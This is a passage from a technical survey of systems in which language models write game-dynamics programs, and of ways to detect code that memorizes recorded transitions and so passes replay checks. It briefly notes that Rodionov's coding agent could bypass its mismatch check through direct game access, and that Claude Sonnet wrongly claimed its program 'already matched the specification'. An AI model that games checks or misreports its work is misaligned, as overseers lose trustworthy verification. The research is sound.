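Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, keep the weighted product but narrow each rule's scope. Their system, OneLife, writes "laws" with a precondition, which determines when the law applies, and an effect, which gives a distribution for a few attributes, such as one zombie's position. A law whose precondition is false is left out of both the prediction and the weight update. They argue that PoE-World's irrelevant experts add noise when the state is complex. In theory, though, an exactly uniform expert cancels out, so the difference should be small.

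They tested this in a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies that move partly at random. A language model played a single episode with no rewards or goals. The system then went through every transition, listed the attributes that had changed, and asked a language model for a law to explain each change. As in ActionSynthesizer, each law is first written to explain a single event.

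In the test, the model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, and the others each broke a rule of the game. The score in the last column is the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave the true state.

| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.5% | 0.322 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weight fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 |
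| OneLife's laws, no weight fitting | 13.0% | 0.429 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 |

OneLife beat PoE-World's weight fitting in 16 of 23 scenarios, each of which tests one game mechanic. Both used OneLife's exploration and laws, because PoE-World's modules were specific to Atari. PoE-World's weight fitting did worse than leaving the weights unfitted, so weights aren't helpful in themselves. Even the best version ranked the true state first less than one time in five. It also picked the better of two plans in all three planning scenarios, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

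Khan and colleagues define a loss that contains only the likelihood, without PoE-World's penalty. They expect the fit to push the weights of incorrect laws toward zero, and it can do this for laws that the record contradicts. But the fit only raises the weight of a law that applies to one recorded state and predicts the outcome correctly.

### One program in a fixed order

*Mind-Studio*, the system that writes game simulators from rare transitions, rejects the mixture of weighted rules because some outcomes depend on which mechanism takes precedence. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player can touch a ladder, a platform and a rope at the same time. A single program can express precedence by the order of its branches, while weights blend the conflicting predictions. In the room, which is deterministic, the fitted weights still give the jump a probability of 89% and an ordinary step onto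 (7, 2) a probability of 11%. A branch that returns (2, 7) before the walking line predicts the jump with certainty.

The comparison between Mind-Studio and PoE-World tested whether the player ended up on exactly the same pixel in the simulator and the real game after one action was held for eight frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the position correctly for 0.3% of the actions that the planner chose, and Mind-Studio for 48.7%. The test is strict, since a model that is right on 90% of frames would get all eight right only 43% of the time if its errors were independent.

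Other results in the same paper are more mixed. With the same planner, PoE-World and Mind-Studio both completed five of the eight subgoals, and so did a language model that predicted the next states directly. On states from random play, Mind-Studio's accuracy in Montezuma's Revenge was 16% and PoE-World's was 5%, but in another game, Alien, PoE-World scored 23% and Mind-Studio 16%. PoE-World also predicted the "up" action in Montezuma's Revenge correctly 49% of the time, compared with 1% for Mind-Studio.

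The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the program's form, either. Mind-Studio gives its language model a file with object types, the meaning of each action and the coordinates of the maze walls. Without that file, the generated program's one-step accuracy on held-out transitions fell from 0.46 to 0.24. PoE-World's own planner was too slow to finish, so the test used PoE-World's predictions with a planner they weren't built for.

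Courtis and colleagues provide some independent evidence on program form from one ARC-AGI-3 game. They gave a language model the same transitions but required different code structures. Programs that had to place each rule inside the class of one object type predicted new transitions worst. Effects that involve several objects are hard to assign to one of them, and a wrong early choice of types was difficult to fix. The best programs kept typed objects in the state and computed their interactions in a shared function.

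But rule order also lets a state guard near the top of the function override every general rule below it, no matter how often those rules predict correctly. Order also doesn't resolve every overlap in practice. Mind-Studio's remaining errors are concentrated where a ladder meets a platform or a skull is near a rope.

### A door that depends on a switch

Changing the model's form can't help if the state lacks the fact that decides the outcome. Suppose the room also has a door at (9, 4), in the right-hand wall, and a switch at (3, 6). The agent can go through the door only after stepping on the switch, and neither the door nor the switch changes its appearance. At step 12 the agent tries to move right from (8, 4) and stays where it is. It steps on the switch at step 30, and at step 37 it tries the door again and gets through. Between the two attempts, it also pushes the crate from (4, 5) to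 (4, 6).

The language model is shown one failure and one success at the same door. Each of these guards matches both outcomes, but the second does so only if the state includes a step count.

```python
    if target == (9, 4) and state["crate"] != (4, 6):
        return state

    if target == (9, 4) and state["step"] < 37:
        return state
```

If the crate hadn't moved and there were no step count, the same action in the same visible state would have had two different results. No function of the visible state could match both, so the repair loop would use up its budget without passing exact replay. The general repair adds a hidden variable, here called `pressed`, which is false when the level starts.

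```python
    tile = state["tiles"].get(target)
    if tile == "switch":
        return {**state, "agent": target, "pressed": True}
    if tile == "door" and not state["pressed"]:
        return state
```

Replay also has to change, because the recorded screens don't show `pressed`. The check has to start at the beginning of the level and carry the variable forward, rather than start each prediction from a recorded screen. If each press of the switch toggled the door, the code that updates `pressed` would need one small change, while the step-count version would need another threshold for every press, at about 10 bits each in a record of 1,000 steps.

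Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid hidden variables by letting every expert read the whole history, so a rule about the door can check for an earlier contact with a switch. They do this because adding a hidden variable changes the input of every expert and may require rewriting all of them. Khan and colleagues don't need hidden variables because their version of Crafter puts everything that determines the next state into the visible state.

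An older method adds hidden state only when it is needed. Das, Tenenbaum, Solar-Lezama and Tavares (2023) wrote Autumn, a small language for grid worlds in which events trigger updates. Their synthesizer first searches for rules that explain the record from the visible state. If some events remain unexplained, it searches for an automaton, a finite set of internal states and the events that switch between them. For the door, two states and one event are enough. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (2023) describes the method as a way to find causal mechanisms, and borrows automata learning to find the control structure of robot programs instead. Piriyakulkij and colleagues object that such restricted languages do well on benchmarks designed together with the language. The restriction excludes many special cases, but also mechanics that the designers didn't foresee.

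### Clusters of special cases

A single special case is weak evidence, since it may be a true exception. Several special cases with something in common are more informative, because they often occur when the state lacks an object type or variable.

| What the special cases have in common | What the state probably lacks | Example in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from different sides lead to the same place | An object type | Four state guards around (7, 2) |
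| They test step counts or objects that play no part in the event | A hidden variable | The door that seems to depend on the crate |
| The same visible state and action have two outcomes | A hidden variable | The door, with the crate in the same place |
| A rule works for some objects of a type and fails for others | A finer division of types | Coloured tiles, some only decorative |

Courtis and colleagues turned this idea into a number, which they call ontology error. Their system, OPINE-World, counts what happened for each combination of object type, action and context, where the context is mainly the types of neighbouring objects. If a combination has occurred n times, C(e) of them with effect e, and the game has shown m kinds of effect, the estimated probability of effect e is

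q(e) = (1 + C(e)) / (m + n).

The added 1 comes from a Bayesian prior that treats all effects as equally likely. The system then divides the entropy of q by log m to get η, which is near 0 if one effect is almost certain and 1 if all are equally likely. Ontology error is the average of η over all combinations, weighted by n. In a deterministic game, a high η means either that there is little evidence or that the combination groups different situations together.

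If the agent has tried the door eight times, with five failures and three successes, in a game with four kinds of effect, η is 0.81. Splitting the attempts by `pressed` explains every outcome, but the weighted average of η falls only to 0.76, because with so few attempts the prior still dominates. With 50 failures and 30 successes, the same split would reduce η from 0.56 to 0.23. But trying a door 80 times would ruin an agent's efficiency score in ARC-AGI-3, so agents there have to work with few attempts, which is when the measure is least sensitive.

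The system also uses a simpler measure to show the agent which effects still need testing. It divides the count of the most common outcome by n + 1 and subtracts the result from 1. For the door, this gives 0.44 for all eight attempts, but 0.17 for the failures and 0.25 for the successes when they are measured separately. A few consistent observations are therefore enough to show that the new variable helps.

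OPINE-World sends the combinations with the largest n × η to the language model and asks for a property that would separate the outcomes. It adopts a property from its own list of candidates only if η falls by a minimum amount and at least one of the resulting groups has enough observations with one dominant effect. The list excludes positions and raw pixels because they could single out particular instances. The language model can also write new properties as Python functions, each limited to a fixed number of values. This limit blocks a property with a different value at every step. But if the state kept a step count, the limit would allow "before step 37", which has only two values and divides the door's outcomes perfectly.

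Courtis and colleagues warn that neither the entropy nor the ranking identifies the cause. A missing variable, a type that is too broad and an error in matching objects between two screens can all produce the same mixture of outcomes.

With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and finished 20 of them. Without the Bayesian layer it scored 58.2% and finished 12. The model alone scored 1.5%. Much of the difference came from games where the system without the Bayesian layer failed to discover a mechanic. In one game it never modelled a button adequately, and in others it repeated similar sequences of moves without testing some interactions. The Bayesian layer both guides exploration and proposes new distinctions, and the comparison removes both at once, so we can't tell how much the better state description contributed. Since ARC Prize has reported that GPT-6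 Astra nearly solves the benchmark without this layer, the result shows only what the layer added to an older model.

### Deciding what the state is

Zeng and colleagues' ARC-AGI-3 setup, Schema, divides the work into two tasks. State grounding identifies the objects, variables and relations on the screen. Mechanism discovery finds how an action changes them and writes the rule as a program. When a prediction fails, either the state description or the rule may be wrong. Their example is the failure to detect the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Lorentz kept the ether and patched the rules with contraction hypotheses, while Einstein removed it from the description of the world. A state guard resembles Lorentz's patch, but his hypotheses covered far more than one event.

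Lehmann and colleagues list mechanisms that support this division, including persistent notes, editable Python hypotheses, tests against the full record, and probes that separate competing hypotheses. Their system, Tycho, does not fix in advance how to split the world into objects or what form the internal state takes, whereas OPINE-World is built around objects from the start.

*Schema* (September 2026) reports results for four configurations. Scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official test setup and from 86.1% to 99.2% with Schema, and the number of games won rose from at most 6 to at least 22. On one game level, an agent that kept its ideas in prose repeatedly returned to the rules for connecting pieces and needed 1,219 actions, while Schema searched the possible arrangements under explicit geometric constraints and needed 279.

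A new state description can also be a special case if it suits only one level. Certification checks that a revised model still fits the record. In one run without it, the agent changed how the program identified the active piece, which improved predictions on the current level but reduced agreement with the whole record from 97.7% to 65.2%. With certification, the final model reproduced 99.6% of the record.

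### Hidden variables that memorize

A hidden variable can hold anything, so certification can't catch every bad one. The extreme case is a step counter, which lets a program look up the recorded outcome for each step. Such a program passes exact replay on any record, even one in which the same visible state had two outcomes, but it can't predict the step after the record ends. An automaton with one state for every step behaves the same way. PoE-World's use of the full history carries a similar risk. A complete history never occurs twice, so a guard that tests all of it fires only once.

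Smaller versions are harder to notice. Suppose the program has a variable `door_open` and a list of the steps at which it changes. In a record of 1,000 steps, each entry takes about 10 bits, less than half the 23.3 bits needed to list a wrong prediction as an exception. If a language model had written the rule about the switch, a simplicity prior would favor that rule. Otherwise, the prior would favor the list of steps over an explicit list of exceptions.

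`pressed` differs from such a list because the agent can change it in a new level, at any step, by walking onto the switch. The agent can't deliberately use a variable elsewhere if it changes only at recorded step numbers or when the crate is at (4, 6).

Randomness makes it harder to choose between weighted laws and hidden variables. Courtis and colleagues limit their method to hidden state that the record determines exactly, and say that random effects would need a distribution over possible states. If a zombie in Crafter sometimes steps left and sometimes right at random, a deterministic program needs a hidden variable that memorizes the sequence of random moves to match the record. A weighted law can instead assign a probability to each direction. But if the zombie is following a hidden patrol cycle, the weighted law will still give only probabilities, and the agent will never learn the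 cycle. After three or four steps, the record looks much the same in both cases.

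## Testing the code on transitions it was not fitted to

A program can use narrow branches, tables of jumps or step counters to reproduce transitions that the language model has already seen. Testing the program on other transitions is the natural way to catch this, but many systems skip that step. In Aguilar Martín's board-game study, where the written rules left out a tiebreak, the 40 random games in the acceptance test had also supplied the counterexamples for each repair. Passing the test therefore meant only that the repair loop had finished, and a program that memorized the games could also pass.

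Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, later tested whether programs that matched one sample of transitions also matched a second. Language models had written 1,034 programs for simulated control tasks, such as steering a cart that can run into a wall, and 650 of the programs matched every transition in their own 40 random runs. Aguilar Martín then tested each of the 650 on 40 new runs without allowing further repairs, and 40 programs failed. All 40 had been written from instructions that left out a rule, such as the one for the wall.

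A fresh sample also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the program's length. If the program was finished before the sample of N independent play-throughs was drawn, and it gets all of them right, then with 95% confidence it goes wrong in at most ln(20)/N of play-throughs, which is 7.5% for N = 40. The bound from description length has to allow for every program the loop could have picked, and for the 500-bit program it would exceed 100% with 40 examples. But if the program fails and the model is given the failures, the sample becomes fitting data, and the next version needs a new one.

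### What to hold out

A held-out test's ability to detect memorization depends on how its transitions differ from the ones used to fit the code. The simplest split holds out a random fifth of all recorded steps, but it works badly because an agent's steps repeat. The 1,000-move walk along the top row of the room contains only 14 different transitions, so every held-out step almost certainly has a copy among the other 800, and a pure lookup table would score 100%.

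Guards on places pass the held-out test for the same reason. Suppose the agent has stepped down onto the tile from (7, 1) six times and jumped each time. The model is given at least one of these jumps unless all six fall into the held-out fifth, which happens in about 6 splits out of 100,000. The state guard it writes for one jump then predicts the others too.

A split works better if it separates transitions by something the guard tests. The table compares four guards that all reproduce the first jump. The narrowest is the state guard with an added condition on the crate's position.

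| Held-out transitions | State guard plus crate position | State guard | Cell guard | Type guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps, with the same jump repeated | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| A new episode, with the same entry but the crate elsewhere | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| All entries from the left | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| The second room | fails | fails | fails | passes, given the partner |

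Holding out whole episodes (play-throughs from the starting position) can expose memorization only where the episodes differ, and they may differ very little if the agent takes the same route every time. Splitting by location or by the arrangement of objects works even within one episode. For instance, a tester can hide every step that starts at (6, 2), or every step taken while the crate was in the lower half of the room. The remaining data must still contain some evidence for the rule. Hiding every entry into the tile would make any program fail, because the model would have no example of a jump.

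In the table, only the second room exposes the cell guard. In a game with several levels, this test requires nothing extra, since the agent can run its existing program on the first moves of a new level before repairing it. Because later levels often add mechanics, a failure there may mean either that the program contains a special case or that it lacks a rule no earlier level needed.

### An unseen session in four Atari games

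*Mind-Studio* uses held-out recorded transitions to choose between several programs written by a language model. The program that most often predicts the player's exact position on those transitions goes to the planner. Because the system takes the highest score instead of requiring a minimum, it passes on the best program even if all of them are bad. The winning score also tends to be slightly too high, since picking the maximum favours programs that scored well by chance. If ten equally good programs had a true accuracy of 46% and made independent errors, the best score on 988 transitions would average about 48%.

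An optional repair step, run up to three times, sends the model up to 20 mispredicted validation transitions and asks for a patch. Those transitions then become fitting data, as they do in PatchWorld. The gains were inconsistent, and the planning results don't use this step.

The same paper compares accuracy on the session that supplied the fitting data with accuracy on a session of random play that was not used to write the program. It uses the same exact-pixel test as the comparison with PoE-World, with each action held for 8 frames, or 16 in Skiing. The researchers chose these lengths because they gave the best held-out scores, which makes the test a little lenient. The last two columns show results for a language model that predicted the outcome directly, without writing a program.

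| Game | Program, fitting session | Program, unseen session | Direct prediction, fitting session | Direct prediction, unseen session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Assault | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skiing | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the program's accuracy fell from 51% to 16% on the unseen session. Direct prediction fell almost as far, from 42% to 12%, though it had no program in which to store transitions. In Alien, the two methods had identical scores. The unseen session was probably harder, so a drop on held-out data alone doesn't show that a program contains special cases. The Assault result is easier to interpret, since a program that had memorized one session could hardly reach 98% on another.

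The researchers also tested every action from each state in the fitting session, including actions that the recorded player had not chosen. They could do this because an Atari emulator can save and restore its state. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program's accuracy over all actions was 26%, half its accuracy on the recorded ones. Direct prediction fell less, from 42% to 27%. This test is useful because it covers new transitions from familiar states, but it can't be run on ARC-AGI-3, which doesn't let an agent go back and try a different action.

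### Longer rollouts and larger numbers

A rollout feeds the program's own predictions back into it for several steps, whereas one-step replay starts each prediction from a recorded state. For a deterministic program in a fully visible environment, a rollout that uses the recorded actions is no stricter than one-step replay. A program that predicts every recorded step correctly, even a lookup table, also predicts the whole sequence, because each prediction it feeds back equals the recorded state.

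Rollouts help when the program has a hidden variable, such as the one that links the switch to the door, because they show whether the code updates it correctly. They also help when the actions are new, because they reach states outside the record, but the tester then needs the real environment or a reliable simulator to supply the correct outcomes.

Small errors also add up over a rollout. In tests by Schwoebel and colleagues, programs that a model had written from the complete rules predicted all 24 rollouts of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted one step at a time got none of them fully right and made its first mistake at step 2.3 on average.

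The programs were also correct on every probe with quantities ten times larger than normal. Such probes can expose a constant that happened to fit every recorded situation. Suppose the program for the room stopped the agent at the right-hand wall with `if target[0] > 8` instead of checking the wall map. It would work in every 10 by 10 room, including new ones, but fail in a 12 by 12 room.

By contrast, the acceptance test in that study checks only that a program runs and keeps certain declared conditions true, with an optional review by a second model. A program can meet those conditions and still have the wrong rules. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the test accepted all of them, although none got every branch right.

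### Predicting before acting

When every action counts against its score, an agent has few transitions to spare for testing. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the human baseline averages about 94 actions per level. If an agent used that many and held out a fifth, the model would have to write the program without the results of about 19 actions.

The agent can instead use each transition twice. It records the program's prediction before acting and compares it with the result afterwards. This is a held-out test because the model finished the program before the outcome existed. The agent then adds the transition to the record for use in replay and repair.

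The plan executor in Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 agent works this way. It runs a planned sequence of actions through the dynamics program and carries out the same actions in the game. After each step it compares the predicted screen with the real one, and at the first difference it stops and saves the mismatch for inspection. The coding agent has instructions to treat any mismatch as an error that it must fix before going on, but it can get around this check because it also has direct access to the game.

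Rodionov justifies this design by arguing that trial and error can't be the main way to check a model, because each action in an unfamiliar environment may take time, cause an irreversible change or lower the score. With the executor, a wrong prediction wastes one step instead of the rest of the route. In the room, an agent that planned to walk from (5, 2) to (8, 2) would stop as soon as the tile sent it to (2, 7).

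In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a statistical method by the forecasts it makes in sequence, each based only on earlier data. He called this approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". This approach scores the procedure that keeps revising the model, not just the latest version. That is useful for dynamics programs because, after a successful repair, the latest version matches all the transitions recorded so far.

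Suppose the agent enters the tile in the first room from all four sides, then enters the teleporter at (4, 6) in the second room from all four sides. It then steps onto the ordinary floor at (7, 2) there, once from above and once from the left. A loop that always adds a state guard mispredicts all ten steps. A loop that adds cell guards mispredicts three steps, which are the first entry into each teleporter and the first step onto the floor cell. A loop that writes the type guard mispredicts two, because it has to learn each teleporter's partner.

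Counting surprises also avoids having to choose an encoding for measuring programs. Listing an exception in a record of 1,000 transitions takes 23.3 bits, so at that rate per wrong prediction the three histories take 233, 70 and 47 bits. But the score depends on where the agent goes. If the agent had entered the first tile only from above and never reached the second room, the loops would have tied at one surprise each.

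### Rules that the sample misses

A program can also lack a rule altogether, usually because no recorded transition required it. For an entry from the left, a program with the state guard and a program with no jump make the same wrong prediction. But when the program has the state guard, the record already contains some evidence for the general rule, so a better repair could have produced it.

Aguilar Martín calculated that if a rule applies in a fraction r of random games, the chance that it never applies in N independent games is (1 − r)^N. His test case was a chess-like game on a 5 by 5 board with a limit of 100 moves, counting both players' moves. If both generals survive to the limit, the player with more pieces wins. This tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games, so r = 0.0253, and the chance that it decides none of 40 games is 0.9747^40 = 0.36. It takes 117 games to bring that chance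 below 5%.

Competent players reach the move limit much more often than random ones, and he estimates that the tiebreak decides about half of their games. To measure how much omitting the rule weakens play, he wrote a model of the game by hand that was correct except for the tiebreak. A planner using this model played 2,400 games against the same planner with the true rules. It scored 0.404, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the true rules. Yet the model agreed with the real game on at least 98% of the states the planner visited.

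Programs GPT-5.4 mini wrote from the incomplete instructions did worse still. Nine of 20 passed the acceptance test at 100%, and none of those nine had a tiebreak in its 40 games. They won 0.345 of their games, compared with a baseline of 0.499. Other mistakes may explain part of the larger loss, since programs the same model wrote from complete rules also scored slightly below the baseline, at 0.471.

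He also proves that no method can recover an unseen rule from the sample alone. If no sampled transition involves the rule, a model that contains it and an otherwise identical model that doesn't will give the same output on every sampled transition. They will therefore have the same accuracy, the same likelihood and the same value of any other score based on those outputs. Only information outside the data, such as the written rules or knowledge of similar games, can favour the correct model.

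Holding out data doesn't solve this problem if the total amount stays the same. As Aguilar Martín shows, if N₁ play-throughs are used for fitting and N₂ for testing, the rule appears in neither set with probability (1 − r)^(N₁ + N₂). Splitting the 40 games into 20 and 20 therefore leaves the chance of missing the rule at 36%. The split does help against special cases, such as when the model memorizes every tiebreak it sees and its program is wrong about all the others.

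| Where the tiebreak occurs | Chance | What the program contains | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| In neither half | 36% | No rule | Accepts |
| Only in the fitting games | 24% | A special case | Accepts |
| Only in the held-out games | 24% | No rule | Rejects |
| In both halves | 16% | A special case | Rejects |

If all 40 games were used for both fitting and testing, the program would always pass. Splitting the games leads to rejection in 40% of cases, and testing on 40 additional games would raise this to 64%. The test detects either kind of failure only if the rule comes into play in a new situation.

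### Examples that did not teach the rule

When the sample does contain a tiebreak, a model could in principle work out the rule. Aguilar Martín tried several ways to get models to do this. Where the table has two figures, the first is for GPT-5.4 mini and the second is for the larger GPT-5.4.

| Added to the incomplete rules | Examples of the tiebreak | Accuracy on the sample | Rule learned | Win rate |
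|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games only | 0 | 1.000 | no | 0.28 |
| Games between competent players | about 2 | 0.9996 | no | 0.28 |
| Games played with the faulty program, over three rounds | 3 to 11 | 0.994 to 0.997 in two rounds | no | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Real examples collected from play | 54 | 0.959 / 0.959 | no | 0.35 / 0.42 |
| Artificial positions | 120 | 0.916 / 0.004 | no | 0.35 / 0.05 |
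| The missing rule, plus artificial positions | 120 | 1.000 | yes | 0.53 |

Each result comes from one program and 30 or 40 games, so the win rates are rough. A measured rate of 0.28 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.16 to 0.43. The consistent failure to learn the rule is stronger evidence than any single figure. The artificial positions could not arise in real play, and the larger model broke correct parts of the program while revising it to fit them.

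A larger experiment makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. Each of the two models wrote 20 programs from 40 games, 20 from 120 and 20 from 200, and received new games each time it repaired a program. None of the 120 programs contained the rule, although 200 games have only a 0.6% chance of containing no example of it. Aguilar Martín then found that his error messages were cut off before the expected values and that his prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, which come too early to include a tiebreak at move 100. He corrected the error messages and ran 12 more attempts. All 12 programs still lacked the rule, though nine had almost everything else right.

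The written rules may have made the tiebreak harder for the models to infer. Without the tiebreak, a game that reaches the limit is a draw, so the examples contradicted the rules. In a small separate test, Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatches and concluded that its program "already matched the specification". An agent in the 10 by 10 room has no written rules, so it may follow the evidence more readily. These models are also several releases old.

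### Narrow patches in continuous control

In the control tasks, models often did learn from examples. The cart's state is its position and speed, and the omitted rule is a wall that stops it. When the sample contained at least one contact, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and a pendulum with a similar stop. Two of the six failures were special cases. In one, the wall was at position 4, but the program stopped the cart only within 0.15 of the wall and at speeds of up to 2.5, so a faster cart could pass through. This patch failed replay because it didn't cover every contact in its own sample.

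The other four failures were pendulum programs that contained the correct stop and a second, imaginary one on the opposite side. All four matched their own samples. Only one failed on a fresh sample of 40 runs. The other three also matched 100 further runs, because none of those runs reached the imaginary stop. Aguilar Martín found the errors by comparing each program with the true simulator on a dense grid of states and actions, which requires access to that simulator.

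The models did much worse with a two-dimensional rule. In this task a moving point stops when it would enter a round patch, and none of the 156 programs written from samples with contacts, including variants with a square patch, had the right region. Many put a straight boundary where the circle should be. When a prompt encouraged the models to think in terms of regions, they drew shapes around the contacts they had seen. An ordinary least-squares circle fit, about three lines of code, recovered the patch from 12 of 20 samples. GPT-5.4 recovered it from none of the 20, even when the instructions stated that the region was a circle. When the instructions also gave the centre, it found the radius every time. The models had no fitting tool, so a coding agent that can run its own calculations might do better.

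Eight programs for the round patch passed on their own samples, but all eight failed on a fresh sample. Four had no rule for the patch because their samples contained no contacts. The other four, which came from the prompt that encouraged regions, had rules that fitted only the observed contacts. The eight programs still scored between 99.4% and 99.97% on the fresh sample, so they would all have passed a test that required 99% accuracy.

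### Testing where the planner goes

A planner can find a missing rule much faster than random play. With the cart's wall at position 8, only 1.1% of random runs touch it, and a set of 40 runs misses it entirely 63% of the time. A planner whose program lacks the wall predicts a large reward on the other side. It drove the cart into the wall in all 20 test episodes and kept pushing until each episode ended. A check like Rodionov's plan executor would have exposed the error at the first contact.

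Aguilar Martín also tested a planner that marks the places where predictions have failed and rejects routes through them. An agent in the room could similarly mark (7, 2) after the first jump. One contact was enough in all eleven settings of the cart's wall and the pendulum's stop. The planner worked less well with round patches, where 7 of 20 episodes failed in the hardest setting.

In the board-game study, Aguilar Martín showed that a single planner-driven game may be enough to expose a wrong model. He built a game in which each player must survive eight moves and then guess the opponent's hidden type. Two random players both survive about once in 65,000 games, whereas competent players always do. He also wrote a model of the game that was correct except for the hidden type in the final round. Its predictions matched in all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a planner that used it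 lost every game. When he replaced one of the 2,000 games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules, four checks failed and the test rejected the model. An agent in an unfamiliar game has no planner with the true rules, but it can check its own plans against the real game as it carries them out.

This kind of test is one-sided because the planner avoids routes that the program wrongly treats as blocked. To find a wall or stop that doesn't exist, the agent has to take an action that no plan calls for, or someone has to examine the code.

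## Finding special cases by inspecting and probing the code

A person, a script or a language model can examine a dynamics program without taking further actions in the environment, either by reading the code (static checks) or by running it on the recorded transitions or altered versions of them (dynamic checks). Neither kind of check can prove that a branch is a special case rather than a true exception, but they can produce a short list of branches to rewrite or test with an experiment.

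### Reading the code

The simplest static check lists every guard that tests a coordinate, an object identifier, a level number or a step count. In the 10 by 10 room, it flags the state guard and the cell guard but not the type guard, which tests only the kind of tile.

The check raises false alarms when the true rule depends on such values. The chess-like game in Aguilar Martín's study ends after 100 moves, so a correct program must compare a step count with 100. The state guard would also be correct for the one-way hatch from the first section. The check also misses a state guard stored as a table of jumps.

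Checking constants can catch that table. A script collects every coordinate pair in the program and its data, then looks for each one on the opening screen and in the record. The pair (7, 2) marks the coloured tile on the opening screen, so it could legitimately appear in the program. The table of jumps also contains (7, 1) and (2, 7), which are ordinary floor on the opening screen and matter only because of what happened in one recorded step. But the type guard's partner table contains (2, 7) too, because only the record shows where the tile leads, so the script would also flag that correct entry. Individual numbers are even less informative, because almost every digit appears somewhere in a room this small.

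A script can also count branches after each repair. Over the ten surprising steps from the previous section, a repair loop that always adds state guards ends up with about ten extra branches, while the type guard needs one branch and two entries in the partner table. A count that grows steadily with the number of counterexamples is a warning sign, provided the script counts table entries too. Growth with the number of levels is less suspicious, because later levels often introduce new mechanics. Rapid growth at the start is also normal, because nearly every early surprise reveals a new rule.

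### Running the code on the record

A standard coverage tool, which logs the lines Python executes, can count the recorded transitions in which each branch runs during replay. This count is the branch's support. Suppose the room's 41 transitions are 30 ordinary steps, 5 walks into a wall, 5 pushes of the crate and the jump. The wall and pushing branches then each have a support of 5, the jump branch has 1, and the check that stops the crate at a wall has 0.

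Low support alone is a poor test for special-casing. The check with no support is a true rule that the agent hasn't needed yet, and a branch for the jump has a support of 1 whether it is a state guard or a type guard. Repetition also inflates support. If the agent steps down from (7, 1) six times, the state guard's support rises to 6. Counting only distinct transitions helps if the crate stays in the same place, but if the agent moves the crate between jumps, all six transitions are distinct and the narrow guard's support is still 6.

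Deleting a branch and replaying the record shows how many predictions depend on that branch. Deleting the wall check makes 5 predictions wrong, and deleting the branch for the jump makes 1 wrong. This number differs from the branch's support when branches overlap. Suppose the agent later enters the tile from (6, 2), and the language model adds the type guard but leaves the old state guard above it. The state guard still has a support of 1, but deleting it makes no predictions wrong because the type guard makes the same prediction. This test is an easy way to find code left over from earlier repairs.

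A script has to delete branches one at a time and replay the record after each deletion. If the program contained both a cell guard and a type guard, the script could delete either without any loss, but deleting both would bring back the original error. A branch can also be useful even if deleting it causes no loss, and this script would delete the rule about the crate and the wall. A more careful script would delete only branches whose predictions another branch already supplies.

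### Moving, mirroring and renaming

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, lets a tester check predictions without the correct answers that are usually needed. The tester changes the input in a way that should change the output predictably, then checks whether it does. In the room, a tester can mirror a recorded transition from left to right by replacing each cell (x, y) with (9 − x, y) and swapping the actions "left" and "right". The jump from (7, 1) to (2, 7) becomes a jump from (2, 1) to (7, 7), with the tile at (2, 2). A program with a general rule should predict the mirrored jump, while the state guard and the cell guard both predict that the agent will walk onto (2, 2).

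The result of the mirror test depends on how the tester treats data that the language model wrote. The type guard passes only if the script mirrors the partner table along with the room. But if the script mirrors every coordinate in the room's description, it also converts the table of memorized jumps, whose key becomes (2, 1) and "down", and that table passes too. The tester can expose the memorized table by moving only the agent, so that it enters the tile from another side, and requiring the same landing cell.

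| Check after one jump | State guard | Cell guard | Table of jumps | Type guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in a guard | flagged | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| Coordinates found only in the record | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Support of one | flagged | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Mirrored room | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Entry from another side | fails | passes | fails | passes |

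Only the type guard passes both of the last two tests, and neither test uses an action in the real room. Moving the crate to a different free cell shouldn't affect whether a distant door opens, so this test catches a guard that makes the door depend on the crate's position. Shifting a whole scene by one column tests the movement rules. Ahmed and colleagues describe a rule that would pass, in which "up" raises the avatar's y-coordinate unless an immovable object already occupies the new position.

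Renaming objects tests for code that checks for specific names. The function that GPT-4o added for Baba Is You handles only the words "rock is flag". If a tester renamed rocks to trees everywhere, in both the objects and the words that the player pushes around, the real game would turn the trees into flags but the program would do nothing. Renaming only the objects would change even a correct program's prediction, because the words in this game determine how the objects they name behave.

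The main danger is assuming a symmetry that the environment lacks. Gravity makes up and down different in Montezuma's Revenge, a hatch may open only from above, and a crate may hold down a button that opens a door. In these cases a correct program fails the test, and an agent that "fixes" the failure replaces a true rule with a false one.

The record can rule out some of these symmetries. If it contains two transitions that are mirror images of each other but have different outcomes, the tester should drop that mirror test. Otherwise, a failed test is best treated as a suggestion for an experiment in the real room, such as entering the tile from (6, 2).

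### The override hook in Rodionov's verifier

A designer can also put special cases in a separate place where a script can find them. Rodionov did this for part of the program in his agent with exact replay. The verifier replays every recorded attempt from level 1 to the current level and compares each screen the program draws with the recorded one, cell by cell on a 64 by 64 grid. It ignores intermediate animation frames.

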